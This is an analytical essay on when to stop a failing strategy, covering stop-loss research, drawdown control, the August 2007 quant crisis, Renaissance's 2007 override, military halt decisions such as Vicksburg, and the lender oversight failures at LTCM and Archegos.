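Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked out when stopping at a loss leaves an investor better off. Their stop-loss rule has an exit threshold, a window over which the investor adds up returns, and a re-entry threshold. Suppose an investor leaves a fund once it has lost more than 10% over three months, and returns after any month in which it gains at least 2%. The fund loses 4%, 3% and 5% in January, February and March, so the investor moves into Treasury bills. The fund then loses 2% in April and gains 1% in May and 3% in June, so the investor returns in July. The investor has missed a net gain of about 2% and earned about 1% on the bills, so stopping cost about 1%.

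The rule uses a long window for leaving and a single period for returning because people tend to err by taking more risk as their losses mount and by staying away too long once they have left.

A single stop proves little, so Kaminski and Lo calculate the average effect, which they call the stopping premium:

stopping premium = p × (risk-free return − expected return while stopped out)

Here p is the share of time the money is out of the strategy. The last term is what the strategy earns during that time, which the investor would have received by staying.

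If returns are independent from one period to the next, the strategy's expected return is the same after a bad quarter as after a good one. A strategy that averages 5% a year more than Treasury bills still does so while the investor is out. If the investor is out 10% of the time, the stopping premium is 10% × −5%, or −0.5% a year. Changing the threshold changes how often the investor is out but cannot make the premium positive.

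The rule reduces volatility by about 5% in this example, but an investor who always kept 5% of the money in bills would get the same reduction for half the cost.

The result can change if losses tend to persist. Kaminski and Lo show that a reasonable rule raises the average return if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as large as the strategy's Sharpe ratio for a single period. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is about 0.14 a month, so the monthly correlation would have to be at least 0.14. For a yearly ratio of 1, it would have to be at least 0.29. In *Stop the Losses!*, Jeon and Masturzo (2025) tested the condition on 900 simulated strategies, each 25 years long with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.025. The stop-loss rule made almost no difference when the daily correlation was also 0.025, helped when it was higher and hurt when it was lower.

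A fund that smooths its reported returns may appear to meet this condition, but the investor gains from that kind of persistence only if the fund pays out at the old, inflated value.

Losses may also be a sign that conditions have changed. Kaminski and Lo fitted a model to futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in which the market switches between a good state and a bad one. The average return was 22.3% a year in the good state and −39.0% in the bad state, and the market was in the bad state about 28% of the time. A stop-loss rule gains if, while the investor is out, the chance of being in the bad state is at least

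(good return − safe return) / (good return − bad return)

With Treasury bond futures as the safe asset, earning 1.2% a year, the threshold is about 34%. An investor who left at random would be out during the bad state 28% of the time, so the rule has to do only slightly better than chance. But the model identified the two states from the whole history, including later data that an investor in the middle of a fall would not have.

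This way of thinking also applies to a strategy that may have stopped working, where the value of stopping depends as much on the alternative as on the strategy. This helps explain why multi-manager hedge funds dismiss people so readily. In the earlier example of a firm with 80 skilled managers and 20 unskilled ones, a 7.5% loss limit removed about 12 skilled and 11 unskilled managers in two years. At 5% volatility, a skilled manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 earns 5% a year more than bills, and an unskilled one earns no more than bills. The dismissed managers would have earned about 2.6% a year above bills, so the firm would lose by moving their capital into bills. But it can hire replacements from the same pool, who would earn 4% above bills on average. Before recruitment costs, the limit therefore leaves the firm better off, even though more than half of the dismissals are false stops.

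### How stop-loss rules have performed

Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on daily prices from January 1993 to November 2011. It moved money from S&P 500 futures into ten-year Treasury futures after losses over windows ranging from three days to more than two years. Rules using daily or weekly returns mostly lowered the average return. Rules using returns over a month or longer could raise it, and one monthly version added 1.5 percentage points a year while cutting volatility by 5 points.

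That is a good result for a rule that sells after prices fall, but it is not strong evidence for stop-loss rules in general. Kaminski and Lo tried many combinations of settings, so the best of them probably did well partly by luck. They also left out trading costs. After selling shares, their rule bought Treasury futures rather than holding cash, and Treasuries tended to rise in those years when shares fell, so some of the gain came from owning bonds at the right time.

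Jeon and Masturzo, who work for the asset manager Research Affiliates, included trading costs and a one-day delay before each sale in their tests. The main test used a portfolio of 12 sub-strategies, which traded shares, bonds, commodities and currencies on signals such as whether an asset looked cheap. Over 25 simulated years, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93. They then withdrew money from any sub-strategy whose drawdown passed a limit, much as a multi-manager firm does with its traders. None of the limits they tried improved the portfolio's return or its Sharpe ratio. The tightest limits caused so much trading that the Sharpe ratio became negative.

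Looser limits, however, cost little and made the worst drawdowns shallower. They would have helped this portfolio in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Western markets, and in April 2025, when new American tariffs alarmed investors. For a second portfolio, which followed price trends, stops helped in 2020 but made no net difference in 2025, because stopping meant missing much of the rebound.

The evidence least favourable to stopping at a loss comes from Varma's study of exchange-traded funds, funds that trade like shares. He published it in the *Journal of Portfolio Management* in November 2025 and summarises it in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*. He examined nearly three decades of data on dozens of funds and found that drawdown rules rarely helped. An investor who sells after a 10% fall often misses the recovery, buys back at a higher price and then suffers another fall. Several such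 losses can add up to more than the single deep drawdown the rule was supposed to prevent.

Varma thinks the rules are popular because of the S&P 500, where severe drawdowns have been up to seven times as common as a normal distribution predicts. He found a somewhat similar pattern in a fund of Japanese shares and no clear pattern in a British one, and the rules did not improve results even in the Japanese fund. This is a reason for caution about Kaminski and Lo's positive results, which came from the S&P 500 alone. Varma also tested pairs of funds, buying one and betting against the other. Drawdown rules seemed to help over the pairs' full history, but mainly because most pairs earned very little, so any rule that closed them would have looked good. The benefit largely disappeared in the periods when an investor would have had a reason to hold the pair.

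Varma also warns against judging a rule by dividing return by drawdown. If two funds each lose 20% in a year, one with a drawdown of 20% and the other 40%, their scores are −1 and −0.5, so the fund with the deeper drawdown looks better. He instead multiplies the two numbers when the return is negative. By this measure, the crash of February and March 2020 was among the worst 0.2% of periods, while by the usual ratio it was only at the 25th percentile.

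Varma runs an investment firm, VS Asset Management, and fund managers benefit when clients stay after a loss. Jeon and Masturzo's employer has the same interest. Their results could still be right, since Kaminski and Lo's theory predicts much the same for any strategy whose losses do not persist. A more serious limitation is that most of these tests used assets or signals that made money over the whole period. Jeon and Masturzo chose their 12 sub-strategies because they expected each to earn a positive return. Stopping such a strategy is nearly always a false stop if the investor can wait long enough. An overseer of an opaque strategy worries most that it has failed for good, and these tests include few strategies that did.

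### Reducing a strategy gradually

Cutting a strategy back in stages makes each mistake smaller. An investor who sells half gets half of any recovery and suffers half of any further loss. The remaining half also keeps producing real results, which help the investor decide what to do next.

Jeon and Masturzo compared selling everything at the loss limit with selling half. Selling half reduced the Sharpe ratio less, and with looser limits the reduction was very small. The difference is partly arithmetic, because selling half incurs half the trading costs and gives up half as much return.

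A smoother method ties the size of the investment to the distance left before the drawdown limit. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, calls this distance the cushion:

cushion = current value − (1 − drawdown limit) × highest value so far

A fund that has peaked at $100 million and has a drawdown limit of 20% has a floor of $80 million and a cushion of $20 million above it. If the fund always invests five times its cushion, it starts with the full $100 million in the market. When its value falls to $90 million, the cushion shrinks to $10 million and the fund keeps only $50 million invested. At $84 million, it keeps $20 million invested. The fund falls below its floor only if its investments lose more than 20% before it can adjust.

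Hsieh proves that any policy certain to respect the limit must keep its investment within bounds set by the cushion. If returns are independent, the best such policy has an expected return at least as high as that of the best policy that always invests the same fraction of the fund. He also found higher returns in simulations based on American share and bond prices from 2015 to July 2026.

The constant fraction is a weak benchmark, though. To guarantee a 20% loss limit over 21 trading days, it must allow for the worst possible return every day, so it can risk only about 1.1% of the fund each day. The cushion policy can risk the whole 20% on the first day because it invests less after a loss. Hsieh's proof does not rank the cushion policy against an ordinary stop-loss, which cannot guarantee the limit because prices can jump past it.

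Reducing the investment gradually does not avoid a negative stopping premium either. When returns are independent, the premium depends only on the average share of money kept out of the strategy. An investor with 10% out on average gives up the same 0.5% a year as before, whether they withdrew it in stages or all at once. A fund close to its floor also has so little invested that it may take years to recover.

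### August 2007

All these calculations assume that one investor's exit does not affect the strategy's returns. That assumption failed in August 2007, when many hedge funds holding similar shares cut their positions in the same week. The funds used computer models to pick shares. They bought some and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market would affect them little.

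Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. Together, these losses came to 7.6 standard deviations, judged by the strategy's volatility in 2006. On Friday it gained 5.92%, and it finished the week down only 0.43%.

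They suggest that at least one large fund or bank sold a portfolio of this kind very quickly, perhaps to meet a margin call on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then reached their own loss limits and sold too, which deepened the losses and made them miss part of Friday's rebound. Khandani and Lo called this account tentative. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, a later study of trading data, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the selling back to July and added that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell had temporarily withdrawn from 8 August.

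Many of the real funds used leverage. Khandani and Lo note that some traders could support the same positions with a quarter of the capital, which would quadruple gains and losses. The following table applies several responses to the simulated strategy from Tuesday to Friday, adding up the daily percentages and ignoring trading costs.

| Response | Result without extra leverage | Result at four times the exposure |
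|---|---|---|
| Hold throughout | −0.9% | −3.7% |
| Leave after Tuesday | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Sell half after Wednesday | −2.5% | −9.8% |
| Leave after Wednesday | −4.0% | −16.0% |
| Leave after Thursday | −6.9% | −27.4% |

Even a fund that left on Tuesday evening, before the worst two days, would have done slightly worse than one that did nothing. A fund whose rule was to wait for a good day before returning would have bought back in the following Monday, after the rebound.

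Any ordinary drawdown test would have wrongly judged the strategy a failure, because the test's mistaken assumptions about returns made its loss of 7.6 standard deviations look practically impossible for a sound strategy. An overseer who knew nothing about the models could still have seen that on Tuesday and Wednesday share and bond markets were fairly calm and other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses, while funds of this one type all lost money together. Forced selling fits that pattern better than a simultaneous breakdown of many separate models. Varma advises investors to check whether a loss is isolated or widespread, and to treat widespread losses as a reason to act. Here, though, the losses at similar funds were a reason to expect a recovery, for anyone able to wait.

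Waiting was dangerous for a fund with borrowed money. At four times the exposure, it would have been down 27% by Thursday night, and its managers could not have known that the selling was about to end.

### Overriding the model at Renaissance

Renaissance Technologies had to choose whether to stop at a loss with Medallion, its private fund for staff. According to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. The fund's share-trading group typically used leverage of four to five times its capital.

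Accounts differ on whether the firm then sold. Bloomberg reports that executives were preparing to sell when the market rebounded. Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019) describes Zuckerman's account, in which Jim Simons, the firm's founder, overrode the trading system and sold shares until the market settled. Zuckerman told Ritholtz (2019) that he had interviewed Simons for more than ten hours and spoken to over 40 current and former employees, so his account of whether Simons sold is probably better informed, although people remember their own decisions selectively.

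Medallion recovered and finished 2007 with a gain of 85.9%. Some employees complained that it would have earned more if Simons had left the system alone, and according to Bloomberg, executives drew the lesson "Don't mess with the models." Simons said he would make the same decision again.

The rebound does not show who was right, because the stopping premium leaves out survival, and Simons was afraid that the firm might not survive further losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a fund has $4 billion left. If it sells, it keeps that money, and if it holds, it has a 90% chance of getting back to $5 billion and a 10% chance of losing everything. Holding has the higher expected value, at $4.5 billion. But if the fund will also earn $20 billion in later years as long as it survives, selling is worth $24 billion and holding only $22.5 billion. The override is then sensible, even though it will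 look like a mistake in the 90% of cases where the fund would have recovered by holding.

Simons also had information that a model trained on past prices might lack. On 9 August he told investors in another Renaissance fund that it had been caught in "a large wave of de-leveraging", according to a Bloomberg report that makloda (2007) reposted on a traders' forum in *RenTec's Quant Equity Fund down 8.7% for August*. He knew other funds were selling, but not how long they would continue.

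People sometimes want to override a model without having information of that kind. Zuckerman told Ritholtz that when share prices fell steeply in late 2018, Simons telephoned the manager of his family's wealth to ask whether to sell or to buy protection, although he had made his fortune by trusting systematic methods over such reactions. Fear alone is not enough reason to override a model, so an overseer who wants to do so should be able to name either what the model has missed or the loss that the organisation could not survive.

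### The halt value in war

An investor who sells a liquid fund receives roughly its market value and can keep the money safe in government bills, whatever the time of year. A commander has no equivalent, because an army that halts may be short of fuel and within range of the enemy. In war, the halt value therefore has to replace the risk-free return. The halt value is what the overseer has left if the strategy stops now, after subtracting any losses from getting out.

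A commander also largely loses the investor's option to return. Kaminski and Lo's rule depends on what the strategy earns while the investor is out, and a fund keeps producing returns for its other clients. A halted offensive produces no such results. By the time the commander wants to resume it, the enemy may have moved reserves and laid mines, so a false stop can be permanent.

Partial withdrawal is also less reliable for an army, which may lose half its troops if it withdraws the other half from a bridgehead, than for a fund, which keeps half of any gain after selling half its shares. Gradual reduction works far better for campaigns of many separate actions, such as drone strikes on supply trucks, than for a single large manoeuvre.

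With these changes, the commander should halt if

halt value > q × value of finishing a sound plan + (1 − q) × value of finishing a flawed one

where q is the probability that the plan is sound, given the news so far. Each value has to include the lives and equipment that the choice will cost from now on.

The numbers in this example are invented. An army must cross a river, march through enemy territory and take a city. Finishing the campaign is worth 100 points if the plan is sound and 0 if it is flawed. The commander starts out 80% confident that the plan is sound and tests it with predictions like those described earlier. Each prediction is 90% likely to come true if the plan is sound and 50% likely if it is flawed. One failed prediction cuts the commander's confidence to 44%, and a second cuts it to 14%.

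| Stage | Halt value | After one failed prediction (continuing is worth 44) | After two (continuing is worth 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 60: the army is intact and in supply | Stop | Stop |
| Midway | 10: it must fight its way back to the river | Continue | Continue |
| Outside the city | 35: it holds high ground with a new supply route | Continue | Stop |

The same bad news justifies stopping before the crossing but continuing midway through it, because stopping midway is much worse. The commander's confidence in the plan has not risen. After a third failure, however, continuing would be worth only 3 points, so the commander should halt even midway.

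A fixed drawdown limit cannot reproduce these decisions, because it depends only on the size of the loss and not on the position you would be in after stopping. A limit strict enough for the near bank of the river would also require a retreat from the middle of the march.

The timing of evidence matters for the same reason. If the commander crosses at once, the campaign has an expected value of 80. If the commander instead waits for the first prediction before crossing, and calls off the campaign if it fails, the expected value rises to 82.8. The test is therefore worth having if the delay lowers the expected value by less than 2.8 points. The same result has no value if it arrives midway, because the commander will continue whether or not the prediction fails. An overseer should therefore schedule the most informative predictions before the halt value falls.

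An AI planner that searches only for the highest chance of success has no reason to preserve a way out. Suppose it offers a second plan with a 78% chance of being sound and a halt value of 60 midway. If one prediction will come due at that point, the second plan is worth 81.5 and the original 80, because the commander could halt the second plan if the prediction failed. The planning office can ask for the halt value at every stage and include it when comparing plans.

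Staff officers can estimate the halt value by counting the boats available for a withdrawal, measuring the distance to the nearest depot and judging whether a position can be defended. They may still be wrong about how the enemy will respond.

### Vicksburg as a plan with a dangerous middle

Hill and Blair quote Sherman's warning that Grant's 1863 plan would take him into a position an "enemy would be glad to manoeuvre a year" to put him in. Sherman was objecting to the plan's halt value. He could see how badly placed the army would be if it had to stop halfway, whatever the plan's chances of success.

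Sherman's alternative was to go back to Memphis and advance on Vicksburg by land. That would have kept the army safe, but Grant thought the public would see it as a retreat and Northern morale would suffer. Halting before the crossing was therefore worth less than the army's physical safety suggested, though still much more than it soon would be.

After crossing the Mississippi on 30 April, Grant marched north-east, away from the river. By the middle of May he had one Confederate army to his west, under John Pemberton, and another gathering to his east at Jackson, under Joseph Johnston. His soldiers took much of their food from local farms, while wagon trains from the landing at Grand Gulf carried ammunition and some rations inland. Historians have therefore qualified the claim, made by Hill and Blair and later suggested by Grant himself, that he cut loose from his supply lines. An army living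 partly off the land could not stay in one place for long, and a pause would have given the two Confederate forces time to combine, so the middle of the march was probably the worst place to halt.

Grant took Jackson on 14 May, defeated Pemberton at Champion Hill two days later and reached the outskirts of Vicksburg on 18 May. His troops soon held the bluffs near the Yazoo River, where steamboats could supply them, and this raised the halt value again. When a large assault on the city failed on 22 May, with more than 3,000 casualties, Grant could stop storming the defences and still continue the campaign. He began a siege, and Vicksburg surrendered on 4 July. A defeat on that scale near Jackson would have left him with much worse choices.

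Vicksburg is famous because the plan succeeded, so we can learn little from it about how often such plans do. In September 1777 the British general John Burgoyne crossed the Hudson on his way to Albany and gave up his line of communication with Canada. As with Grant at Vicksburg, his last good opportunity to stop came before the crossing, because halting on the next stretch would be dangerous. American forces stopped him near Saratoga, and he surrendered his army on 17 October.

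### Lives already lost

A serious objection is that this reasoning excuses sacrificing more lives in a failing offensive. The commander can nearly always argue that retreat would be worse, and that argument gets easier to make as the army's position worsens.

The formula does not count past losses as a reason to continue. Suppose an offensive has already cost 10,000 lives. Withdrawing would cost another 1,000, while continuing would cost another 4,000 and offer a 30% chance of taking the city. The 10,000 are dead under either choice, so the government has to decide whether a 30% chance of taking the city is worth the extra 3,000 lives. If it would have refused that exchange on the first day of the war, it should refuse it now, because wanting the dead not to have died in vain does not make the city more valuable.

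Past losses favour stopping because they may be evidence that the plan is flawed, which lowers q, and because they leave a smaller army to finish the job, which lowers the value of continuing.

A government can still let sunk losses affect its decision by counting them as something else, usually damage to its reputation. Future damage to a country's credibility can legitimately lower the halt value, but nobody can measure it well and it tends to grow with the commitment. In July 1965 George Ball, a senior American diplomat, warned President Lyndon Johnson that heavy casualties in Vietnam would start an almost irreversible process, because the United States would then be unable to stop short of its aims without humiliation. He was predicting that the halt value would fall, so he argued for getting out early. Johnson sent more troops, and the same concern for reputation later became an argument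 for staying.

The people running a campaign should therefore not be the only ones to estimate the losses from halting it. Before the campaign begins, a separate staff can write down the halt value for each stage and the number of lives the government is prepared to risk from that stage on. If the commander later claims that withdrawal has become impossible, the government can compare the claim with the earlier estimate and ask what has changed.

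## Why lenders did not stop Long-Term Capital Management or Archegos in time

A limit written in advance restrains the people running a strategy only if someone can and will enforce it. A hedge fund's lenders can enforce one within days by refusing new credit or demanding more collateral. Yet in 1998 and 2021, lenders let a fund grow until its collapse threatened them too. The lenders to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, could not see what risks it had taken with their competitors. Credit Suisse, which lost the most when Archegos Capital Management collapsed, had measured the danger and set limits but did not enforce them.

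### LTCM's trades and borrowing

John Meriwether, a celebrated bond trader, founded Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics, and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. They looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. If both prices rose or fell by similar amounts, the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The fund profited when the price gap closed.

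MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* (2006) describes LTCM's trades, using interviews with the partners and their rivals. Investors pay slightly extra for the newest US government bond because it is the easiest to sell, and that premium fades once a newer bond appears. Two companies, Royal Dutch and Shell, split the income of one oil group 60:40, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than the split justified. LTCM also sold five-year options on share indices. The option prices made sense only if American shares would swing by 20% or more a year, but the actual figure had been between 10% and 13%.

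Most of these gaps were tiny, so LTCM borrowed heavily. One trade earned $35 million on a position of $5 billion, or 0.7%. But LTCM had put up only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital, so the return on that capital was 28% to 35%.

LTCM's investors earned about 40% after fees in 1995 and 1996 and nearly 20% in 1997. The fund then returned $2.7 billion to them because it saw too few attractive opportunities, according to *Case Study*, a University of Houston timeline, but it did not reduce its positions in proportion. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, states that LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and held more than $125 billion of assets that August, which is over 25 times its January capital. If it had kept the $2.7 billion, that ratio would have been about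 17.

### What the August loss implied about the risk model

By 31 July 1998, LTCM's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion, a loss of about 15% since January. On 17 August, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt, and investors rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets. LTCM had mostly bet against such assets, so the price gaps it expected to narrow widened almost everywhere. It lost $1.8 billion in August, which left $2.3 billion. Its assets were now worth more than 50 times its capital, because leverage rises automatically when capital shrinks faster than positions.

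LTCM had told investors how much its results should vary. *Risk Budgeting* gives the disclosed figures as a standard deviation of $45 million a day and $206 million a month. The August loss was therefore

$1,800 million / $206 million ≈ 8.7 standard deviations

If monthly results followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a loss this large would occur about once in several million times the age of the universe. It is far more likely that the model was wrong. A loss this large would occur about once in ten years only if the monthly standard deviation were around $750 million, nearly four times the disclosed figure.

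The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by the square root of 21, the number of trading days in a month. This understates the risk when one day's losses are followed by more, as they were in August once losing traders began to sell. The daily figure was also too low, since LTCM lost $550 million, or 12 daily standard deviations, on 21 August alone.

The model also assumed that LTCM's trades would seldom lose money together. MacKenzie reports that the correlation between positions had typically been 0.1 or lower, that LTCM cautiously ran its analyses at about 0.3, and that in the crisis the figure rose to around 0.7. For n equally risky positions, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

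v × √(n + n × (n − 1) × correlation)

where v is the standard deviation of one position. LTCM had 13 major positions. If they were equally risky, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the monthly figure by 43%, to about $295 million, and August would still be a loss of six standard deviations. Even perfect correlation would leave it above five. So LTCM had underestimated how far each price gap could move, as well as how closely the gaps would move together.

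Investors could have noticed a problem before Russia defaulted. LTCM's past returns imply a Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.7 to 2.3, depending on the volatility figure used. For a sound fund with that record, the drawdown formula in an earlier section gives a limit of 7% to 13% below the peak, which the fund would exceed only 5% of the time. LTCM was about 15% down by the end of July. This warning was not conclusive, because the formula sets limits that are too tight for strategies with rare large losses. Investors could do little in any case, because they had agreed to leave their money in the fund for at least three years.

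### What each overseer knew

| Overseer | What they knew before August 1998 | What they could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, mostly banks and other institutions | Monthly results and a summary of the expected risk | Very little during the three-year commitment | Stayed |
| Lenders and trading partners | Their own trades with LTCM, plus balance sheets that did not show where its risks lay | Demand more collateral, charge more or refuse to trade | Most accepted LTCM's terms, but some firms refused to deal with it |
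| Futures regulator | LTCM's leverage and large derivatives positions at the end of 1997, and its daily positions on US futures markets | Ask questions and alert other regulators | Found nothing to question |
| Federal Reserve | A survey in which banks named LTCM as a large hedge fund | Check how the banks actually lent | Accepted that the banks' procedures were adequate |

The lenders had the most power of these overseers, but each controlled only its own part of the borrowing. LTCM borrowed short-term against bonds from about 75 firms and had private derivatives contracts with about 50. If 50 banks each limit their business with a fund to $2.5 billion, the fund can build up $125 billion of positions without any bank exceeding its limit, while all 50 rely on the same few billion dollars of the fund's capital.

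LTCM avoided using the same bank for both halves of a trade, and a bank that saw only one half could not tell how the whole position would behave. The fund's total leverage did appear on its balance sheet but did not stand out. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the leverage ratio at 28 for LTCM, 30 for Merrill Lynch and 34 for Goldman Sachs.

Lenders felt safe because they held collateral, but it covered only what LTCM owed them at the time. If LTCM defaulted, a bank would need time to sell the collateral and replace its contracts, and prices could move against it meanwhile. Banks normally cover that risk by asking for initial margin, which is extra collateral at the start of a trade, but LTCM had negotiated terms without it. GAO reports that the partners' reputations impressed lenders, who competed for their business. The firms that refused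 to deal with LTCM did so because they thought it would not tell them enough about its strategies, a decision they could make without a better model than their rivals had.

Regulators in turn relied on the lenders. They looked for each bank's largest exposures after subtracting collateral, and LTCM was not among them at any bank. Days before officials visited the fund in September, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money."

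### Why LTCM could not sell

MacKenzie reports that after the August loss LTCM still had about $4 billion of working capital, including unused credit, and needed only $2.1 billion of it to support its positions. Many of its trades had also become more attractive. The Royal Dutch premium, for example, had risen from 8% to as much as 17%, and anyone who could hold the trade until the premium disappeared in 2001 would have made a large profit.

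LTCM could not wait, because other traders had learned that it was in trouble. On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the August loss, and the letter became public almost at once. LTCM held a small amount of bonds tied to hurricane damage, and their price fell by 20% that day, although the risk of hurricanes had not risen. Its larger positions were too big to sell quickly without pushing prices down further, and dealers who expected a forced sale had no reason to buy early.

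LTCM's trading partners could gain by valuing its positions harshly. When markets froze, nobody knew what the long-term options LTCM had sold were worth. Banks that had bought them chose high values within the plausible range, so LTCM had to hand over more collateral. Each bank was taking a sensible precaution against a default, but together their valuations cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses, and made a default more likely.

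Some traders with no claim on LTCM appear to have profited too. MacKenzie cites Cai's analysis of records from the Chicago Board of Trade, where LTCM had to buy bond futures to close its bets. Traders there seem to have bought futures, apparently legally, a minute or two before LTCM's broker did, so that they could sell them to LTCM at a higher price.

### How fourteen firms took over the fund

By 21 September LTCM was close to running out of cash. It estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion. Any one of them could limit its loss by seizing and selling collateral before the others did, but if they all tried to do so, they would be selling similar assets into the same falling markets.

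The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main lenders together and encouraged them to look for the least disruptive solution, but lent no public money. On 23 September, after another group's offer to buy the portfolio fell through, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for control and 90% of the fund. The earlier owners kept 10%, worth about $400 million, or roughly a tenth of what their holdings had recently been worth.

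The firms paid about $257 million each on average, while a default could have cost some of them $300 million to $500 million. They could also hope to get the investment back. Once they owned the fund, they had much less reason to value its positions harshly, because any money they gained that way would come largely from themselves. They sold the portfolio gradually and finished by December 1999.

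The lenders still stopped LTCM late. They could have limited it at little cost in 1997 by demanding initial margin. By September 1998, an immediate halt would have caused the collapse they feared, so they had to put money into the fund to wind it down slowly.

### Three explanations of the collapse

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, blames LTCM's failure on reliance on recent history and a concentration of risk. LTCM used the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Suppose ten trades all have a true volatility of 10%, but recent data show figures from 7% to 13%. A program that looks for low risk will pick the trades showing 7% and underestimate the portfolio's risk. The best of many backtests looks too good for the same reason, and the remedy is similar. An overseer needs a risk estimate from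 a model that was not used to choose the strategy.

The President's Working Group emphasised excessive leverage and weak discipline by lenders. On this view, the overseer's main job is to add up the borrowing and insist on a cushion against losses before trouble starts. The group recommended more public information about hedge funds and better risk management by the firms that lend to them, but did not propose a legal cap on the funds' leverage.

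MacKenzie considers the leverage argument nearly true by definition, like blaming a plane crash on the plane having taken off. He points out that the five largest investment banks had an average leverage of 27 at the end of 1998, about the same as LTCM's early that year. This comparison has become less reassuring since he published it in 2006, because Lehman Brothers, whose ratio was 28 in GAO's table, failed in 2008. The banks also had other income to fall back on that LTCM lacked.

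His own explanation is that LTCM's success led other funds and banks to imitate its trades, until together they held what he calls a "superportfolio". In July 1998 Salomon Brothers closed its American arbitrage desk and began selling similar positions quickly. After the Russian default other holders sold too, either because they had lost money or because nervous managers and investors told them to. Each sale pushed prices against those who had not yet sold. Trades with no economic connection began to lose money together because the same firms held them.

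To test this, MacKenzie compared markets where LTCM had different positions. A swap spread is the gap between the interest rate on a common derivative and the yield on a government bond. A rush to safety should widen it everywhere. Between early summer and September, it rose by 0.40 percentage points in Britain and 0.23 in America, where LTCM had bet on a fall. It rose by only 0.06 in France, where LTCM had bet on a rise, and 0.07 in Japan, where its bets offset each other. This pattern fits the selling of copied positions better than it fits a general panic.

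One weakness in the evidence is that much of the price data came from JWM Partners, the firm that succeeded LTCM, and the partners had reason to prefer an account that blamed imitators. But they had been cautious with their models, assuming higher correlations than those observed and testing the portfolio against extreme events. These precautions did not protect against the risk created by other investors holding the same trades.

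An overseer who accepts this explanation has to find out who else is following the strategy and what would happen if they all abandoned it at the same time. Some funds that traded shares by computer learned the effects of such an exit in August 2007. Allied armies using similar planning systems could face a similar problem if their plans all rely on the same port or the same reserve of aircraft.

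The explanations are compatible. LTCM's model made its positions look safe, its borrowing left it dependent on nervous lenders, and imitation by other traders made many of its trades fail together. Accounts differ more sharply over value-at-risk limits, which require a trading desk to cut back when the loss it could plausibly suffer becomes too large. MacKenzie suggests that these limits may have added to the forced selling. Jorion later argued that there was no evidence of such systems destabilising markets, according to *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002).

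### Archegos and limits that nobody enforced

Archegos managed the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a New York investor whose earlier fund pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It made large bets on a few companies through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank usually buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to the client, who puts up only a small margin. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for the bank's board, describes how the bank handled the account.

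In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on swaps from about 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also static, meaning its dollar amount did not increase when the shares rose. If a client puts up $7.5 million for a swap on $100 million of shares and the shares double, the bank pays the client the $100 million gain, and the original margin then covers a fall of only 3.75%. At a 7.5% margin, the client could use that gain to support another $1.3 billion of swaps.

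The bank measured the danger in two main ways. It estimated its potential exposure, which was the most it should expect to lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. It also ran a stress test to estimate the loss in a market crash. Archegos repeatedly exceeded the bank's limits on both measures.

| Date | Limit | Measured exposure | Credit Suisse's response |
|---|---|---|---|
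| April 2020 | Potential exposure: $20 million | More than $200 million | Accepted the business side's view that the margin was adequate |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure: $20 million; stress loss: $250 million | Just under $530 million; about $800 million | Replaced the "Severe Equity Crash" test with a milder "Bad Week" test |
| September 2020 | Stress loss: $250 million | Nearly twice the limit, even on the milder test | Took the case to a new committee, which set no deadline |
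| February 2021 | Both limits raised, to $50 million and $500 million | Still growing | Asked for $750 million of extra margin and got $500 million, mostly from collateral it already held |

The bank had reasons for some of these decisions. Archegos had always met its margin calls. The bank had also changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and staff distrusted the new figures for all clients. But the stress test used a different method and showed the same risk, so the bank should have given that distrust less weight.

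The main reason for the delay was commercial. When the risk department proposed asking for $1 billion more, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." The unit responsible for daily risk checks worked inside that business, and its new head had handled the Archegos account in a sales role. A junior analyst saw the problem and reported it to his supervisor, but neither could make the unit act.

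In February 2021 the bank's software team calculated that the margin rules the bank already used for other trades would require another $3 billion from Archegos. The report found no evidence that the head of the unit passed this figure to the risk department. He asked for less strict rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal. On 8 March the committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress. Over the next two weeks the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in trading gains.

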